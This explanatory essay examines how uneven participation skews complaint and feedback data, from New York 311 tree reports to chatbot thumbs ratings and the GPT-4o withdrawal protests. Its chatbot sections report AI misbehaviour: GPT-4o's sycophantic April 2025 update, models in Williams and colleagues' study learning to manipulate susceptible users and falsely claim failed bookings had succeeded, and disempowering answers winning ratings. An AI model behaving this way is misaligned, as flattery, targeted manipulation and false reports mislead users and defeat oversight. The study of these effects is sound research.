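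One solution is to find a second measure of the problem that doesn't rely on complaints. Kontokosta and colleagues tried this for heating by training a model on past heat and hot-water violations. The model used features such as a building's age, value and boiler to predict which of about 140,000 apartment buildings would have a violation in the winter of 2016–17. It predicted a violation in 19,317 buildings (13.8%) where nobody complained, and no violation in 7,498 (5.4%) where somebody did. The first group tended to be in neighbourhoods with more unemployment, more residents with limited English and larger minority populations, while the second group tended to be where rents and incomes were higher.

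The comparison depends on how good the predictions are. Inspectors had issued violations in only about 5% of the buildings over the whole training period, so many of the 19,317 silent buildings probably had working heat. If inspectors mostly visited buildings where tenants had complained, the violation records also contain the bias they are being used to measure.

### Using duplicate reports

Liu and colleagues avoid the need for a second measure by using duplicate reports. Several people often report the same branch, and cities already record this.

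They treat the reports about one problem as a Poisson process, the standard model for independent events that occur at a steady average rate. At a rate of $\lambda$ reports per day, a problem open for $T$ days attracts $\lambda T$ reports on average, and the average wait before the first one is $1/\lambda$ days. Nobody can observe that wait directly, because nobody recorded when the problem began.

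The first report proves that the branch exists, and from that moment the city can count. A Poisson process has no memory, so the wait from the first report to the second has the same average as the unseen wait before the first. The later reports therefore identify $\lambda$. If $\tilde M_i$ is the number of further reports about problem $i$ between the first report, at time $s_i$, and the end of observation, at time $e_i$, the estimate is

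$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\sum_i \tilde M_i}{\sum_i (e_i - s_i)}$$

This is the total number of duplicates divided by the total time during which duplicates could have arrived. In the example, the average figures would be:

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Fallen branches (unknown to the city) | 100 | 150 |
| Branches with at least one report | 95 | 95 |
| Further reports | 205 | 55 |
| Days observed after first reports | 683 | 552 |
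| Estimated $\lambda$ per day | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average wait, if the branch stayed put | 3.3 days | 10 days |

The two counts of 95 listed branches no longer look alike. Since every branch in the example lasts ten days, the city could also recover the true totals of 100 and 150 by dividing each count by the share of branches that get reported. This is a form of reweighting that estimates the response rate from the complaints.

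The estimated reporting rate depends a good deal on when counting stops. Liu and colleagues stop when the department inspects the tree or issues a work order, or after 100 days at most. The stopping time may depend on reports already received but not on future ones, so inspecting heavily reported problems sooner doesn't distort the estimate. In a simulation with a true rate of 2, stopping at the last report gave estimates between about 8.6 and 9, because it left out the time without reports that followed.

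The method also works only if callers report problems independently. One resident who rings five times looks like five witnesses, so Liu and colleagues used anonymised caller details from the parks department to remove repeat calls where they could. If neighbours discuss a problem and only one of them rings, several witnesses are counted as one. The method therefore suits trees and potholes, which strangers walk past, but doesn't easily handle bed bugs in a flat, and it can't be used for damp bedrooms, which only one household sees.

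### How large the gap is in New York

The New York data cover 223,416 requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. The department labels duplicates only for problems that it has inspected, which rules out over a third of the requests, and 81,638 separate incidents remained after cleaning. Liu and colleagues then estimated how the reporting rate varies with the type of problem, the size and condition of the tree, the inspector's risk score and the location. For a tree of average size, the estimated average waits before anyone reports a problem are:

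| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition, highest risk score | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition, medium-high risk | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Roots, sewer or pavement, tree in fair condition, lower risk | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

The differences are larger between smaller areas. When Liu and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each census tract (an area with a few thousand residents), people in downtown Manhattan reported comparable problems at about three times the rate of people in Queens.

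These figures depend on one modelling choice. More incidents go without a second report than a simple Poisson process would predict. Most never get one, so the main version of the model assumes that about two thirds of them could not. Some are personal requests to prune a tree. The threefold figure comes from a model that includes this assumption. Without it, Manhattan's estimated rate is only about 3% above that of Queens. Liu and colleagues describe the two versions as giving similar results, which is true for most of the coefficients but not for this contrast. The assumption is reasonable, but it leaves the exact size of the gap less certain than the narrow statistical margins suggest.

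Tropical Storm Isaias let the researchers check their predictions, because for once they knew roughly when the damage had happened. The storm hit New York on 4 August 2020, and the department received 15,266 requests in a day, compared with a usual 200 or so. When the researchers sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the groups' average predicted and real delays were closely correlated (0.88). For single incidents the correlation was only 0.20, so the method is a poor guide to the delay for any one tree. The check also doesn't separate the type of problem from its location, and much of the agreement could come from the type.

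### Who reports faster depends on the city

The Chicago data are larger, with 949,352 requests to the transportation and water departments between March 2019 and July 2022, mostly about things like street lights, potholes and signs. Both datasets end before residents could easily have a chatbot draft a complaint. The table shows how the reporting rate changes when an area is one standard deviation higher on a characteristic. Liu and colleagues tested each characteristic separately, alongside the details of the incident.

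| Characteristic of the area | New York | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Population density | +8% | +7% |
| Income per head | +5% | −5% |
| Share with college degrees | +4% | −5% |
| Share white | +6% | 0% |
| Share Black | −4% | −2% |
| Share Hispanic | +3% | +7% |

In New York, richer, whiter and more educated areas report faster, as research on political participation would predict. In Chicago, richer and more educated areas report more slowly. Liu and colleagues call the Chicago results "largely consistent" with New York's, which is fair for density and for the large gaps between places, but not for income. If Chicago copied a correction from New York that gave extra weight to poorer areas, it would be helping areas that already report slightly faster.

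Density matters because more people walk past a broken tree on a crowded street, so this part of the gap reflects the number of witnesses more than people's readiness to complain. In New York, density doesn't explain the whole gap. After adjusting for it, the associations with income and the white share of the population remain, but the association with college degrees disappears.

All these associations are small next to a threefold gap. Differences of 4–8% per standard deviation add up across several characteristics, but tract-level estimates vary well beyond what income, race and education account for. Some places report less for reasons that census data don't capture.

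### What the parks department could do with the estimates

Uma Bhandaram, a co-author of the study, works for the parks department. The team used the estimates to find where the delays arise. For trees in the highest risk group, they added the estimated wait before the first report to the recorded waits for inspection and repair. The typical total was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens. If the city had dealt with equally risky trees equally fast everywhere, the wait would have about doubled in Manhattan and fallen by about 60% in Queens.

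Some of this disparity arises after residents complain. Residents of the Bronx report serious problems quickly and then wait a long time for a crew. According to Liu and colleagues, cutting the inspection and repair stages to a day each in the Bronx, Queens and Staten Island would bring those boroughs roughly level with Brooklyn. Matching Manhattan would also require residents outside Manhattan to report sooner or inspectors to go out without waiting for a call.

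The department was considering three changes. It could rank problems by when they probably began instead of when somebody first called. In the example, a newly reported branch in West would then count as having waited ten days, and one in East about three. It could also put more crews into areas with slow reporting, or send inspectors to quiet areas without waiting for a call. The first two changes help only when somebody eventually calls, while inspectors can also find branches that nobody would have reported.

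### A model that learned where people complain

The parks department ranks trees by rules that people wrote. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) show what can happen when a model learns from the complaints instead.

The researchers combined New York data from 2021 to 2023 on 9.6 million 311 reports, covering 139 types of problem, and about a million inspection ratings for streets, parks, rodents, food businesses and consumer complaints. The reports cover the whole city but depend on who calls. The ratings are sparse (the city rates each street only about once a year), but the inspections don't depend on complaints. Some rodent inspections do respond to complaints, so the researchers kept only those that looked like scheduled sweeps of whole blocks.

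Their model learns two things together. It estimates the true condition $r$ of each neighbourhood for each type of problem, borrowing information from adjoining neighbourhoods, and it estimates the chance of a report as

$$P(\text{report}) = \sigma(\alpha r + \theta^{\top} X)$$

where $X$ describes the residents and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. The inspections let the model separate $\alpha$, the effect of real conditions, from $\theta$, the effect of who lives there. As in Liu and colleagues' work, reports alone can't separate them, at least without strong extra assumptions.

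Balachandar and colleagues then trained a version on reports alone and tested both on later data. The scores are correlations with what actually happened:

| | Later inspection ratings | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on reports and ratings | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Model trained on reports alone | 0.10 | 0.54 |

The reports-only model had learned where people complain. It forecast complaints better than the other model, but its estimates of where conditions were bad were nearly useless. A city that chose the model that best predicted next month's calls would pick the wrong one, and its own figures would give it no reason to suspect the mistake.

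Unequal participation explains only some of the 0.10. Residents may complain about things in a park that inspectors don't score, in which case even equal reporting would predict the ratings badly. Reports were useful for predicting rodent ratings, but for each of the other four types, the reports-only model's correlation with the ratings was 0.1 or lower. Even the rodent result may not hold in other cities, because Balachandar and colleagues cite work by Casey, Wilson and Yokum in Washington, D.C., where rodent complaints did not accurately predict what inspectors found.

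Where inspections established the true condition, the model could also measure who reports more. In equally bad conditions, New York tracts with higher incomes, more graduates, more white residents and higher population density were more likely to send a report. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern for trees using a different method, so the New York result is hard to dismiss as a by-product of either method.

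### Training complaint handling by reinforcement learning

*Scaling the Queue* (Aldridge, Donat and colleagues, 2026) proposes a software agent to help New York's Department of Buildings handle complaints about boilers, scaffolds, lifts and missing heat. The agent would receive each complaint with some facts about the building and neighbourhood, then recommend an action such as inspecting now or deferring. It learns by reinforcement, trying actions on historical or simulated data, receiving a numerical reward for each, and shifting towards actions that earn more. The reward depends on speed, cost, keeping homes habitable and, unusually, how evenly the agent treats richer and poorer areas.

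The results are mixed. On 167,379 boiler records, the better of two agents recommended 59,439 inspections and missed 169 of 13,170 defects. For lifts, a simple balancing rule did better than either agent. Aldridge and colleagues report that adding the evenness term brought rich and poor areas close to parity but reduced throughput by about 4–7%. They call their results prototypes and acknowledge that the classifiers for general complaints failed on 2020 data held back for testing.

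Their warning about the records is more useful than the scores. The department learns whether a complaint was justified only if someone inspects the site. Suppose East and West each send 100 complaints, 20 of each about real defects, but inspectors follow up 80 from East and 20 from West. The records will show about 16 defects in East and 4 in West. An agent that treats uninspected complaints as harmless will conclude that a complaint from East is four times as likely to be justified, and will send even more inspectors there. The next version of the agent will train on the results. The feedback loop that Hashimoto and colleagues described depends on badly served people giving up, but this one would continue even if everyone in West kept complaining at the same rate.

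Aldridge and colleagues suggest following up a random sample of low-priority complaints, auditing the results by neighbourhood, and giving the agent extra reward for inspecting areas with few recent visits. The random sample seems the most important because it produces evidence not selected by the agent's past choices.

They also want to correct for unequal reporting with the duplicate method, but their proposal appears to contain a serious error. It estimates an area's tendency to report as one minus the share of its complaints that are duplicates, so an area with more duplicates gets a lower score. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, it should get a higher one. In the fallen branches example, the formula would score East at 0.32 and West at 0.63, and would then estimate about 950 branches in East and 240 in West, when the true numbers are 100 and 150. An agent that used these estimates to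 distribute help evenly would send most of it to East, which already complains most. The paper also lists the correction as work still to do, so it is unclear whether the reported results include it. Either way, a system with an explicit fairness term can still favour the people who complain most if that term estimates need from miscorrected complaints.

### Do complaints carry real information?

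Calls to complaint lines are still good evidence about which problems are urgent. New Yorkers report hazards about 3.3 times as fast as illegal tree damage and about twenty times as fast as trouble with roots, sewers and pavements. Even within the same category, they report trees faster when inspectors rate them as riskier. In Chicago, people report open fire hydrants fastest. Balachandar and colleagues likewise find that a rating one standard deviation worse raises the odds of a report by about a fifth.

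This defence works well for comparing two problems on the same street, but much less well for comparing two districts. Complaints depend on both how bad a problem is and how readily local people report it, and differences in reporting remain even when the problem is serious. The table of waits can't prove this, because that version of the model applies the same Manhattan–Queens ratio to every kind of problem. Liu and colleagues also fitted a version in which the gap between boroughs could vary with risk. Among the most dangerous trees, those in Manhattan had on average already been dealt with by the time anyone first reported one in another borough.

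How quickly residents report a problem is an imperfect guide to its importance. Parks inspectors say that residents have trouble noticing root and sewer problems because they are often underground. The 111-day wait in Manhattan partly reflects what people can see from the pavement. A department guided only by calls will favour visible faults in rich and poor neighbourhoods alike.

### Capture without a campaign

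Queens can wait longer than Manhattan without anyone in Manhattan wanting it to. Each caller wants one branch removed, and the department sensibly puts early and frequent reports first. An area that reports slowly therefore waits longer for the first call, then gets lower priority because fewer people call afterwards. In the example, a listed branch attracts about two further reports on average in East and about 0.6 in West. The advantage also seems to last, since New York's richer areas reported more readily in both the tree data from 2017 to 2020 and the wider data from 2021 to 2023.

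Whether this amounts to capture depends partly on the standard used. If service should follow need, equally dangerous trees should wait equally long, and a wait of 2 days in one place and 14 in another is a large failure, although staffing and crew locations may cause some of it. But a branch over a crowded street endangers more people, so part of Manhattan's lead may be deserved if the number of people at risk also counts. Crowding doesn't explain why richer areas report faster than poorer areas of the same density. The Chicago example is a reason not to assume that well-off areas always benefit most.

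The tree data show that allocation was skewed, but not that the parks department's objective was captured. The calls did not change the department's aim of removing dangerous branches, but it had poorer information about some districts. For its objective to change, the calls would have to alter what it counts as a problem. It might, for example, come to treat untidy verges as more urgent than cracked pavements because its most frequent callers did. The reports-only model comes closer to this because it was trained to predict complaints, but Balachandar and colleagues tested it on past data, and no crews acted on its output.

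They could also expose its mistake, because inspectors had gone out and rated the streets. An independent visit can establish whether a hanging branch is there. But no inspector can supply the correct rating when people's feedback teaches a system how blunt its answers should be, or whose convenience should come first.

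## Rating buttons in chatbots

Most chatbots put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. Companies can train their systems on the clicks, which can change the systems' goals, whereas calls to New York's parks department changed only what the department knew. Nobody has to obey a chatbot, though, and dissatisfied users can stop using it.

### How few answers get a rating

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied an assistant that helps Google's own programmers write code. They analysed nine weeks of logs from spring 2025 for 372 randomly chosen regular users. The programmers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Those ratings fell in about 120 of 6,300 conversations. Each conversation belongs to one person, so at most about 120 of the 372 programmers rated anything, and about two thirds or more never did. The figures don't cover the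 lightest users, because the researchers left out people who had made ten requests or fewer, a cut-off based on the median.

A low response rate does not necessarily bias the average rating, and a large service still gets many ratings. At Google's rate of 2% of conversations, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would collect ratings on two million of them. As with big surveys, that volume would not make the raters representative.

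People react much more often in what they type than with rating buttons. Nam and colleagues had a language model judge the mood of each follow-up message and found a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of turns, with roughly seven negative for every positive one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also finds that negative reactions are frequent and positive ones rare in the later messages of public chatbot conversations. Part of the reason is that a complaint can get you a better answer and praise usually can't. The mix of reactions therefore depends on what people can gain by reacting, as well as on how satisfied they are.

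The Google logs also contain a little evidence on the loop that Hashimoto and colleagues described, in which people whom a system serves badly stop using it and so stop supplying data. Programmers whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were less likely to use the assistant at all in the next. The correlation was only 0.15, and people abandon tools for many reasons, but it is in the direction the theory assumes.

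### Who clicks

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, within six months of the chatbot's launch. More than three quarters were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had already used AI or data-science tools in some depth. These figures describe everyone surveyed, not specifically the users who rate responses.

The survey's sample represents neither ChatGPT's users nor the users who rate its responses, as Cooper and Zafiroglu acknowledge. They posted the survey on their own social media accounts and on forums for AI enthusiasts, then recruited more people through Prolific, a site that pays people to answer surveys, where they screened for chatbot use and for having given feedback. Unsurprisingly, 84% of respondents had used at least one of ChatGPT's feedback features. The researchers could not correct the sample by weighting it, because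 figures on either group were not publicly available.

Comparisons within the sample are slightly more informative but still shaky, because people who seldom opened ChatGPT and never rated it had little chance of seeing the survey. Daily users were more likely than others to have clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, though the association was weak. People with experience of AI tools were more likely to have written a comment. Most demographic differences were small. The few respondents who had given no feedback most often said they hadn't known they could.

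Daily users have more conversations to rate, and if they also click more readily, their share of the ratings grows further. Suppose 10 people have 20 conversations a month each and 90 people have two. If everyone clicks equally often per conversation, the 10 supply just over half of the ratings. If the 10 click twice as often per conversation as the others, they supply 69%. A company could remove this imbalance by counting each account once, although it might reasonably think that people who use the product every day have more at stake.

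Of the 152 people in the survey who had written comments, most wanted to improve the product or report a fault, and hardly any gave a social or ethical concern as their main reason. The buttons record whether an answer suited the user who received it, so a system that learned public rules from them would get little information about how those rules affected other people.

### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

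On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and well liked. The signals' relative weights shape the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

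A signal that is harmless at a low weight can change which answer scores highest when its weight rises modestly. Suppose the older signals score a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs ratings score the flattering one three points higher. If the thumbs ratings carry a fifth of the total weight, the frank answer wins by 0.2 points, and if they carry three tenths, it loses by 0.2. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account gives no weights.

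Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test that gave the new model to a small number of users and tracked their ratings, their choices between answers and their usage. The results of the test and of the automated evaluations were favourable, but none of the evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether their impressions justified holding back the update, and it launched because users in the test had liked the model.

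OpenAI now acknowledges that this was the wrong decision. The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of signal used in training. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will tend to earn them in a test, much as the New York model trained only on complaints was good at predicting complaints.

OpenAI monitored the release for two days, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. For some releases, it also plans an opt-in trial for users who want to give feedback. The trial may catch problems earlier, but its feedback will come from another group of volunteers.

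The episode is good evidence that a rating channel can help to change a very widely used model, even when nobody intends it. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users by October 2025, according to a press report that Anthropic researchers have cited. The episode is much weaker evidence about unequal voice, because OpenAI did not report who had clicked. If nearly everyone enjoys agreement in the moment, a model trained on ratings from every user would have changed in the same way, and no group would have been favoured. Shapira and colleagues' work on reward models that favour agreement makes this explanation plausible.

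Unequal voice can explain chatbot flattery only if users who click the rating buttons enjoy agreement more than users who don't. Tastes do seem to differ, since some users protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. The company could test the explanation by asking a random sample of users to rate answers and comparing their ratings with the volunteered ones. If both groups favored flattery by the same margin, the problem would not come from differences in who clicks.

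### Ratings of conversations with Claude

Researchers from Anthropic and the University of Toronto have since studied real ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled 563,612 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from late 2024 to November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up.

The researchers looked for *disempowerment potential*, which they divide into three kinds. The chatbot might leave the user with false beliefs, for example by agreeing that the neighbours are spying on them. It might make moral judgments for the user, such as declaring a partner toxic. Or it might take over personal decisions, for example by writing a break-up message that the user sends unchanged. A Claude model graded the conversations, and in a validation test its grades were within one severity level of human grades more than 95% of the time.

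Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Sharma and colleagues report that this held across subject areas, so it does not arise only because people rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about code.

Ratings fell well below the baseline when users had acted on the chatbot's advice or adopted its judgment and the conversation showed signs, often including regret, that this had gone against their own values. But when users had apparently come to believe something false, ratings stayed above the baseline, presumably because the users still believed it. Ratings can reflect harm that users notice before they rate, but a thumbs-up remains in the data if the user regrets following the advice a week later or never discovers the mistake.

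The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also warn that the raters are self-selected and may click mainly when a conversation goes very well or very badly. The gap could partly reflect who clicks. If people who ask a chatbot to settle a quarrel usually click when they like its verdict but just close the window when they find it presumptuous, the ratings would overstate how much users like verdicts. Sharma and colleagues' data are consistent with both this explanation and a general preference for verdicts.

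The mix of raters also seems to change over time. Among rated conversations, the share with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, as did signs of vulnerability such as isolation or acute distress. The researchers consider several explanations, including a change in who gives feedback. If programmers mostly rate conversations when the code fails, and the code fails less often as models improve, programmers would send fewer ratings. People with personal problems would then make up a larger share of the ratings, and so carry more weight, without changing their behavior. The share of rated conversations about software did decline over the period, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

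The preferences users show in their ratings may not reach the finished model at full strength. Sharma and colleagues took 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model (also called a reward model) to pick the best. The preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more candidates did not change the share of disempowering answers much. The preference model therefore favoured such answers less than the raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it did not discourage them either. The grader was noisy, so the real effect may be somewhat different.

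### When a model can tell users apart

A chatbot can give different people different answers, so a group too small to change the average can still shape how the model treats people who resemble its members. In the cases discussed so far, a small group mattered only if it could change a shared score.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started from a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and rated the replies. The researchers labelled especially well and badly received conversations as thumbs-up or thumbs-down, retrained the chatbot on those labels, and repeated the cycle.

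In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist for simulated users tempted by things like drugs or violence. Some users rewarded it for encouraging the harmful wish, and their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The rest came across as independent and gave sensible feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from these hints and encourage their harmful wishes, while still giving everyone else proper advice.

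A developer who looked at average behaviour would hardly notice the manipulation. Williams and colleagues found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often rated the manipulative models no worse than the originals. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harm, though it sometimes improved the test scores. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

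Every simulated user gave feedback, so unequal turnout didn't cause this result. The susceptible 2% were heavily outnumbered, yet their ratings determined how the chatbot treated them. They were also the ones harmed, so they didn't gain at others' expense. The result matters for unequal voice because real groups contain people who never click. If the dependent-sounding users who enjoy encouragement rate it highly, and similar users who would prefer a straight answer stay silent, the model could learn to encourage both. Williams and colleagues didn't test that case, but it follows from how their chatbot sorted people by background rather than by what each person wanted.

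Another of their settings is closer to public administration. A chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users who heard about the failure tended to rate the chatbot badly. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. A landlord's chatbot could similarly learn to tell tenants that a repair has been booked when it hasn't. A tenant might give a thumbs-up and discover the truth only days later, when no plumber comes.

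These demonstrations took place in artificial conditions. The researchers designed feedback that rewarded bad behaviour, and they claim only that it is realistic for some minorities of users. The model was also small and old by current standards. The researchers expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective, but they did not test this.

### Correcting ratings by topic

Developers could try to correct some of the participation bias before they act on the ratings. Morandi and Viswanathan, whose simulations showed how inaccurate raw ratings can be, start with a reweighting method that needs no information about the users. Software sorts conversations into topics by their wording, estimates quality within each topic, and then weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of the ratings.

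Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations on two topics:

| | Coding | Relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Users satisfied | 90% | 60% |
| Conversations rated | 800 | 1,600 |

True satisfaction is 84%, but the raw average is only 70% because two thirds of the ratings come from conversations about relationships. Weighting each topic by its real share of conversations brings the average back to 84%.

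Like the landlord's weights, this correction works only if, within a topic, the chance of a rating does not depend on whether the answer was good. If 4% of satisfied users and 14% of dissatisfied users rate their conversations about relationships, there are still 1,600 ratings, but only 30% are positive, and the corrected figure for the whole chatbot drops to 78%.

Morandi and Viswanathan regard this assumption as strong, and their preferred version relaxes it by presuming that unhappy users are a few times likelier to click. It still assumes that nothing else about a conversation affects whether it gets a rating, once its topic and quality are known. The presumption can also backfire. When they simulated users whose satisfaction made no difference to clicking, the raw average was off by just 2.5 percentage points and the preferred method by 12.5. (The paper's summary puts the smallest error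 of the raw average at 25 points, which its own results table contradicts.)

Claude's half-million ratings, 79.8% of them thumbs-up, are consistent with very different satisfaction rates, depending on this guess. If satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click, about 80% of conversations satisfied people. If dissatisfied users are two and a half times as likely to click, which is the central assumption in Morandi and Viswanathan's method, the figure is about 91%. If they are half as likely to click, because they tend to leave without comment, it is about 66%.

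Topics are also the wrong unit for studying capture. Suppose people with many friends to consult and people with none ask about relationships in equal numbers but want different kinds of answer. If only one group rates the answers, weighting by topic does not reduce that group's advantage. The method estimates the average quality of answers as though each were simply good or bad, and it was not designed to show which users an answer is good for.

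### Training on user feedback in 2026

Sharma and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that human feedback still plays a central role in the later stages of training, and that developers now combine it with artificial data, often generated from written descriptions of how a model should behave. Human feedback here includes the judgments of paid raters, so it is unclear how much ordinary users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings count. The researchers are wary of training models to win short-term approval. They suggest teaching preference models to value users' independence directly, and collecting evidence on how people fare later.

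Nam and colleagues propose searching conversations for frustrated or delighted messages, which people didn't intend as feedback, and building training data from them. At Google, this would raise the share of turns with feedback from 0.6% to about 8%. It would also give more weight to people who show their feelings when they type, and it couldn't include anyone who had stopped using the assistant.

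A company could avoid the participation bias in user feedback by relying on AI judges, which never decline to answer, but it might then lose corrections that only users could have made. In the experiments in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), language models fixed more of their errors when they could see the user's complaint, yet AI judges that compared the two versions frequently preferred the one written without it. Sometimes that preference was fair, because both versions had solved the problem and the preferred one was better in general. But the judges tended to go wrong on the cases that the model had failed to fix without the complaint. The paper speculates that users supply information the models lack.

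## The user campaign that brought back GPT-4o

Besides rating responses, a chatbot's users can complain in public, circulate petitions and cancel their subscriptions. ChatGPT users did all three in August 2025 after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, and the company brought the model back within days. Unlike ratings that go straight into training, a public protest works through the company's leaders, who decide how to respond.

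### From removal to retirement

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI also removed the menu that let people pick an older model. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately. Some users had lost a tool they relied on for work, and others felt they had lost a friend. In a post with 10,000 upvotes, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

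When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions on Reddit, several users told him they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025). By Sunday 10 August, Altman had announced that GPT-4o would return for paying subscribers. He said that usage would guide how long it stayed and that GPT-5 would soon have a warmer tone. Free users, who had also lost GPT-4o, did not get it back.

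Even subscribers only partly regained access to GPT-4o. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model when a conversation became emotional, whichever model the user had selected.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Supporters circulated petitions, and when Altman appeared on a live podcast, the host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI still retired the model on the planned date.

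### How access became a default

Between the two protests, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT talks to everybody. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), published on 12 November, describes the most used version of the new model as "warmer by default". The rollout began with paying users and then extended to free users, who had got nothing from the return of GPT-4o, and to people who had not logged in.

The same release expanded the menu of preset styles, which now included Friendly, Professional and Candid, and started a trial of finer controls over traits such as warmth and emoji use. Unlike a preset, which affects only the people who select it, a default affects everyone who never opens the settings. ChatGPT users can change the default, but if a landlord's system changed its standard repair hours in response to a protest, tenants who had said nothing would have to accept the new hours.

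In the January announcement, OpenAI (2026) says it restored GPT-4o after "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users", who are on paid plans. These users wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI says this feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and lists improvements to personality, creative work and customisation. AI companies rarely name a subset of paying customers as an influence on models that everyone uses.

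OpenAI was about to disappoint these same users when it made the statement, so it had a reason to stress how well it had listened. "Directly shaped" could mean that staff rewrote the model's instructions or changed its training data or reward signals. In its November announcement, OpenAI credited users in general. The timing supports the company's account, because Altman promised a warmer GPT-5 in the same few days that he restored GPT-4o. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) also linked the new tone to users who had "openly rebelled" when ChatGPT's personality changed. This evidence doesn't show how much of the warmer default came from the protest rather than other feedback.

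### What the 0.1% figure measures

According to the January announcement, only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. This figure does not measure the share of ChatGPT's users who forced the company to reverse its decision in August.

By January GPT-4o was an optional older model for paying customers. When it came back, they had to turn on a setting to see it. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit post complaining that the older models were "buried in settings". OpenAI's 0.1% appears to be a share of all users, most of whom could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. The figure also excludes people who used the model weekly and people who had already left ChatGPT.

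The absolute number is uncertain too. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts it at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, the number would be at least 800,000.

Use of GPT-4o before August is no better a guide to how many people wanted it back, since most users were on it simply because it was the default. A survey of randomly chosen users, including free ones, could have estimated the number, but OpenAI mentions no such survey in either of its announcements.

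### Who protested, and what they asked for

The best evidence on participation comes from posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, written by only 381 accounts. Ten accounts wrote 416 of the posts (28%), twice the combined total from the 208 accounts that posted once. The busiest account posted 79 times in nine days.

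Wu's collection is larger, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from 6,270 accounts, or about one for every 110,000 of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in August. The number of accounts understates the size of the protest, since people also complained on Reddit and elsewhere, but the people posting were clearly a tiny and very active part of the user base. Neither collection shows their income, age or subscription.

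Lai and a second researcher read every post in the August collection. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, about 13% described practical dependence on it, and some did both. Lai also searched them for language about lost choice. Posts with such language were nearly twice as likely as others to talk about rights, consent or having a say (28% versus 15%), but not clearly more likely to express grief. People seem to have objected to how OpenAI made the change as well as to losing the model.

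Users' reactions also differed by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that a company listening mainly to English speakers would get a different idea of what its users had lost.

Wu used a language model to sort the posts by what they demanded. Among the 27,560 posts that made an explicit demand, the most common were:

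| Demand | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| Explanations and accountability from OpenAI | 46% |
| Restored or continued access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| An end to changes in how the model behaved, such as switching and safety restrictions | 21% |
| More user control over the choice of model | 20% |
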